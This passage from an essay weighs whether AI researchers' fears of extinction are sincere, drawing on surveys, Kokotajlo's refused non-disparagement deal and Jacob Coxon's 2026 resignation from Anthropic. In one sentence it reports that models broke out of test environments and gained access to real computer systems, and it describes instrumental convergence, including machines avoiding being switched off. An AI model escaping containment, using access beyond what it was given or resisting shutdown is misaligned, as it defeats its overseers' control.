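The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Scher and colleagues report that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to the extremely bad outcome in the last question. But most participants also thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and a researcher could consistently believe both.

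Few of these researchers worked on safety, and government restrictions on AI would have made many of their jobs harder. They also answered the questionnaire in private, so a frightening number would not have brought them investors or grants. The survey is therefore good evidence that the fear had spread well beyond people who profited from it.

The survey is much weaker evidence about how likely extinction is. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so the third answer in the table should never be higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but a change of wording should not have made that much difference if the researchers had firm estimates in mind. The last question was also flawed, because people asked to divide 100% among five outcomes tend to put something on each. Training a neural network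 is also a different skill from forecasting what a society will do with it, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

The low response rate could also have skewed the result. If researchers who gave extinction at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a true share of about 23% would have produced the survey's 38%. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias by paying people and revealing little about the questions in advance, but could not rule it out.

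AI Impacts had a stake in the subject as well. It relied largely on grants from Open Philanthropy and other donors worried about AI, and it had once been based at Yudkowsky's institute. This funding could have influenced which questions AI Impacts asked and which results it emphasized, but the funding could hardly have determined how thousands of researchers answered.

These numbers measure opinion in 2023, before most of the progress that alarmed people in 2026. Severin Field published a smaller survey of 111 AI experts in 2025. Of those experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that machines with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried participants were the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps the sceptics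 had not heard the best arguments, or perhaps people who were already worried were more likely to learn the vocabulary. The sample is too small to read much into the exact percentages.

### Kokotajlo's shares

Unlike people who answer a survey, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing most of what he owned when he left OpenAI. He had researched AI governance there since 2022, and he left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated at 85% of his family's wealth.

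The news site Vox exposed the agreements that May. Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's shares, so Kokotajlo kept his. His refusal is still impressive, because he could not have counted on keeping them when he decided.

In most of the cases critics complain about, the speaker may have made money from the warning, but here the company offered him money to stay silent. Someone who had only pretended to fear AI would have had good reason to sign. He might also have refused out of resentment or a strong belief in free speech, but he had been writing about the danger for years, starting before he joined OpenAI, and he continued afterward. He now leads the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes one future in which machines kill nearly everyone. This work gives him an income and a reputation that depend on people taking the danger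 seriously, but he had neither when he turned OpenAI down.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent about three years in the industry, nearly all of it at OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

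He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not say it was fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. In his view, private companies should not be making that decision alone. He also called on his former colleagues to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The public had recent reasons to listen. That summer, PBS noted, both companies had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems.

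Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." If anything, he said, many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press to sound sensible, but he heard the same people express fear in private.

The adoption version of the charge predicts the opposite. Coxon did not name the executives, and his account depends on his honesty and on whom he happened to talk to. But he worked on making models more capable, and we would expect fewer people in that work than on a safety team to have taken the job because they were afraid of AI.

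He also gave up money to say it. Anthropic's staff had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares, and Coxon left after four, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Two more months would have given him shares at almost exactly the time of the company's stock market listing. Someone trying to profit from alarm would have waited until November to publish the same post, and kept the shares.

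How much he lost is unclear, because the value of the shares he would have received is not public. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so his remark about having nothing to gain applied to only one of the two companies he had criticised. If alarm raised the value of every lab, he would have benefited a little. But he was urging people to distrust OpenAI and to reconsider working there, which was unlikely to help his investment.

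He gained a lot of attention by resigning. His post had over 115 million views within about a day, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* described him as going from obscurity to fame overnight. He could not have relied on this, since Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million in two days, by Lichtenberg's count. The resignation is therefore a fairly good costly signal, though weaker than Kokotajlo's refusal, which put at risk shares he already owned.

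Coxon also said some things that did not help his case. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure would lead to later. Someone inventing a scandal would have had reason to say he had seen one. Coxon also thought people there were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China.

### Hubinger and the colleagues who agreed

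Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making an AI's goals match what people want) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

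Hubinger had far more to gain than Coxon because he still worked for Anthropic, and Seymour had wondered why the company apparently approved of his message. The first half of the message suits a company trying to sell itself as the careful builder of a dangerous technology. But such a company would not want its head of alignment science to announce, as Hubinger did in the second half, that it had no plan for controlling the technology.

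Anthropic did not behave as if it had arranged the message. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company answered Coxon by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for corporate communications professionals, concluded that the colleagues who agreed with Coxon had harmed the company more than his departure had.

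Hubinger was lead author on a 2019 paper about how a trained model might acquire goals its makers had not intended, and he worked at Yudkowsky's institute before joining Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. His Anthropic shares can't have caused a fear he had already published, but they could have influenced when he repeated it and how bluntly.

Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". The following day Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board and had once led alignment research there, wrote in a statement quoted by Axios that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently. "If that happens then most people could die," he wrote. All these people had chosen to work on safety, so their agreement is weak evidence of how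 common the fear was among engineers or salespeople.

By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, had signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Some of them may have feared extinction, but people can want a slower pace for many reasons, so signing the letter doesn't show that they did.

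Gary Marcus is one of the most useful witnesses because he thinks the warning is wrong. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepted that Coxon was in a position to say what people at the two labs commonly thought, and that at least some of them really believed it. He objected that expertise in building AI does not extend to war or politics, and that he had never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He also argued that ten years of such talk had made the labs richer, with investors adding billions each time. He gave no evidence that the talk caused the investment, but his argument would still apply if everyone who gave the warnings was sincere.

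### Was the resignation part of a campaign?

Goertzel, who had attacked the "Scary Idea" in 2010, at first accepted that Jacob Coxon was a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. A week later, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argued that Coxon was a long-standing believer who had gone into the labs, chosen his moment and received help from an organised network.

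Goertzel's evidence concerns Coxon's life before OpenAI. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to use technology to change politics. The college had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 Good Ventures gave him a $20,159 scholarship from a programme for people concerned with the long-term future, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of tax filings. Goertzel called the exact figure "online gossip", since the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He also pointed out that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers charity, had for years encouraged talented people to take jobs at AI labs and change them from within.

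If Goertzel is right, Coxon is less independent than he first appeared. We should not count him as an engineer converted by the technology itself, and what he saw at the labs may have seemed more alarming because he arrived expecting to be alarmed. He would also be a good example of the selection effect.

But the same history makes it harder to argue that he adopted the belief for gain. It would mean he had held it since before ChatGPT, before he had any shares, and when the most he stood to gain was a scholarship worth far less than the pay he later gave up. Goertzel did not dispute this, writing that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that working from within was not a stupid idea. Coxon was also open about his plans, telling TIME that Kokotajlo's project had inspired him and that he hoped to do similar work explaining to the public what was coming.

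Marcus complained that some critics had lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and that one widely shared thread had called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence.

Pirate Wires, a technology publication, made a more damaging accusation on 24 September. SmokingJoe (2026) copied its announcement to the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Pirate Wires said that Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation, but that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent clients in AI safety, was booking his interviews. A source with "direct knowledge" said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

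The sources are anonymous, and the publication is not neutral, since its founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Thiel's venture capital firm. Even if the report is accurate, the young man's denial could have been true when he made it. He had no experience of journalists and more than 100 million people were reading his post, so he might have hired a publicist the next morning. If the publicity firm was already working for him when he denied it, he misled people, and listeners should be less willing to take his word on other things. The claim about Soares matters most, because it implies that somebody knew the resignation was coming.

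Even if somebody planned the publicity for Coxon's warning, that hardly helps to show whether he was sincere, because a sincere person and a cynic are about equally likely to plan. Someone who believes that humanity may be about to die has an excellent reason to want as many people as possible to hear about it, and will choose a good week, tell allies and get help with the press. Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook in 2021, also had a public relations firm, and her documents were genuine. Coxon published no documents, which is a better reason for caution than his choice of publicist, although serving colleagues confirmed the main thing he said about them.

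If Coxon, Soares and others agreed in advance to speak in the same week, their warnings count as one campaign rather than as evidence that several people had separately become alarmed.

A larger audience doesn't make the warning more credible either. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post spread further than earlier ones because the public had already turned against AI for other reasons. Surveys found that at least 71% of respondents opposed local data centres. He also describes what economists call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it, whether or not it is true. Cruz, who had treated such fears as a reason for foolish regulation, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. He may have been reacting to the argument or to the number of people reading it.

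### From the staff of 2026 to the founders of 2015

Others inside the labs shared Coxon's alarm. On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted training to stop.

These employees were talking about particular models they worked with, and a model can be too dangerous to release without being able to kill everyone. But they had little to gain by speaking. A long delay could have cost them a great deal, and they could not have known that Anthropic's shares would rise when it announced a delay the following week. Because the employees were anonymous, they could not become famous for the warning, but outsiders also cannot check who they were or how many of their colleagues disagreed.

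By the end of 2026, there was strong evidence that many people inside the labs sincerely feared what they were building. Their sincerity does not prove that the people who founded the labs, or who warned before them, were sincere too. Suppose a founder in 2015 had talked about danger purely to attract idealistic engineers. If it worked, the company would later be full of engineers who really believed in the danger, just as it would be if the founder had been honest.

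Their testimony is more useful about the leaders they have worked with. Coxon said that executives were more frightened in private than they admitted. If the warnings had begun as a trick that the leaders still laughed about in private, one of the hundreds of worried employees would probably have noticed by now, and some who left on bad terms had every reason to say so. This is decent evidence about what the leaders have believed since about 2023. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, because a person can start by repeating a useful story and come to believe it after watching the technology improve.

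For the years before that, the best evidence comes from people who were already on record at the time. Legg described his fears in a 2008 doctoral thesis, and Hubinger published his own fears two years before Anthropic existed. Coxon joined OpenAI about eight years after Altman's blog post on superhuman machines, too late to have heard what Altman said privately when he first asked Musk for money.
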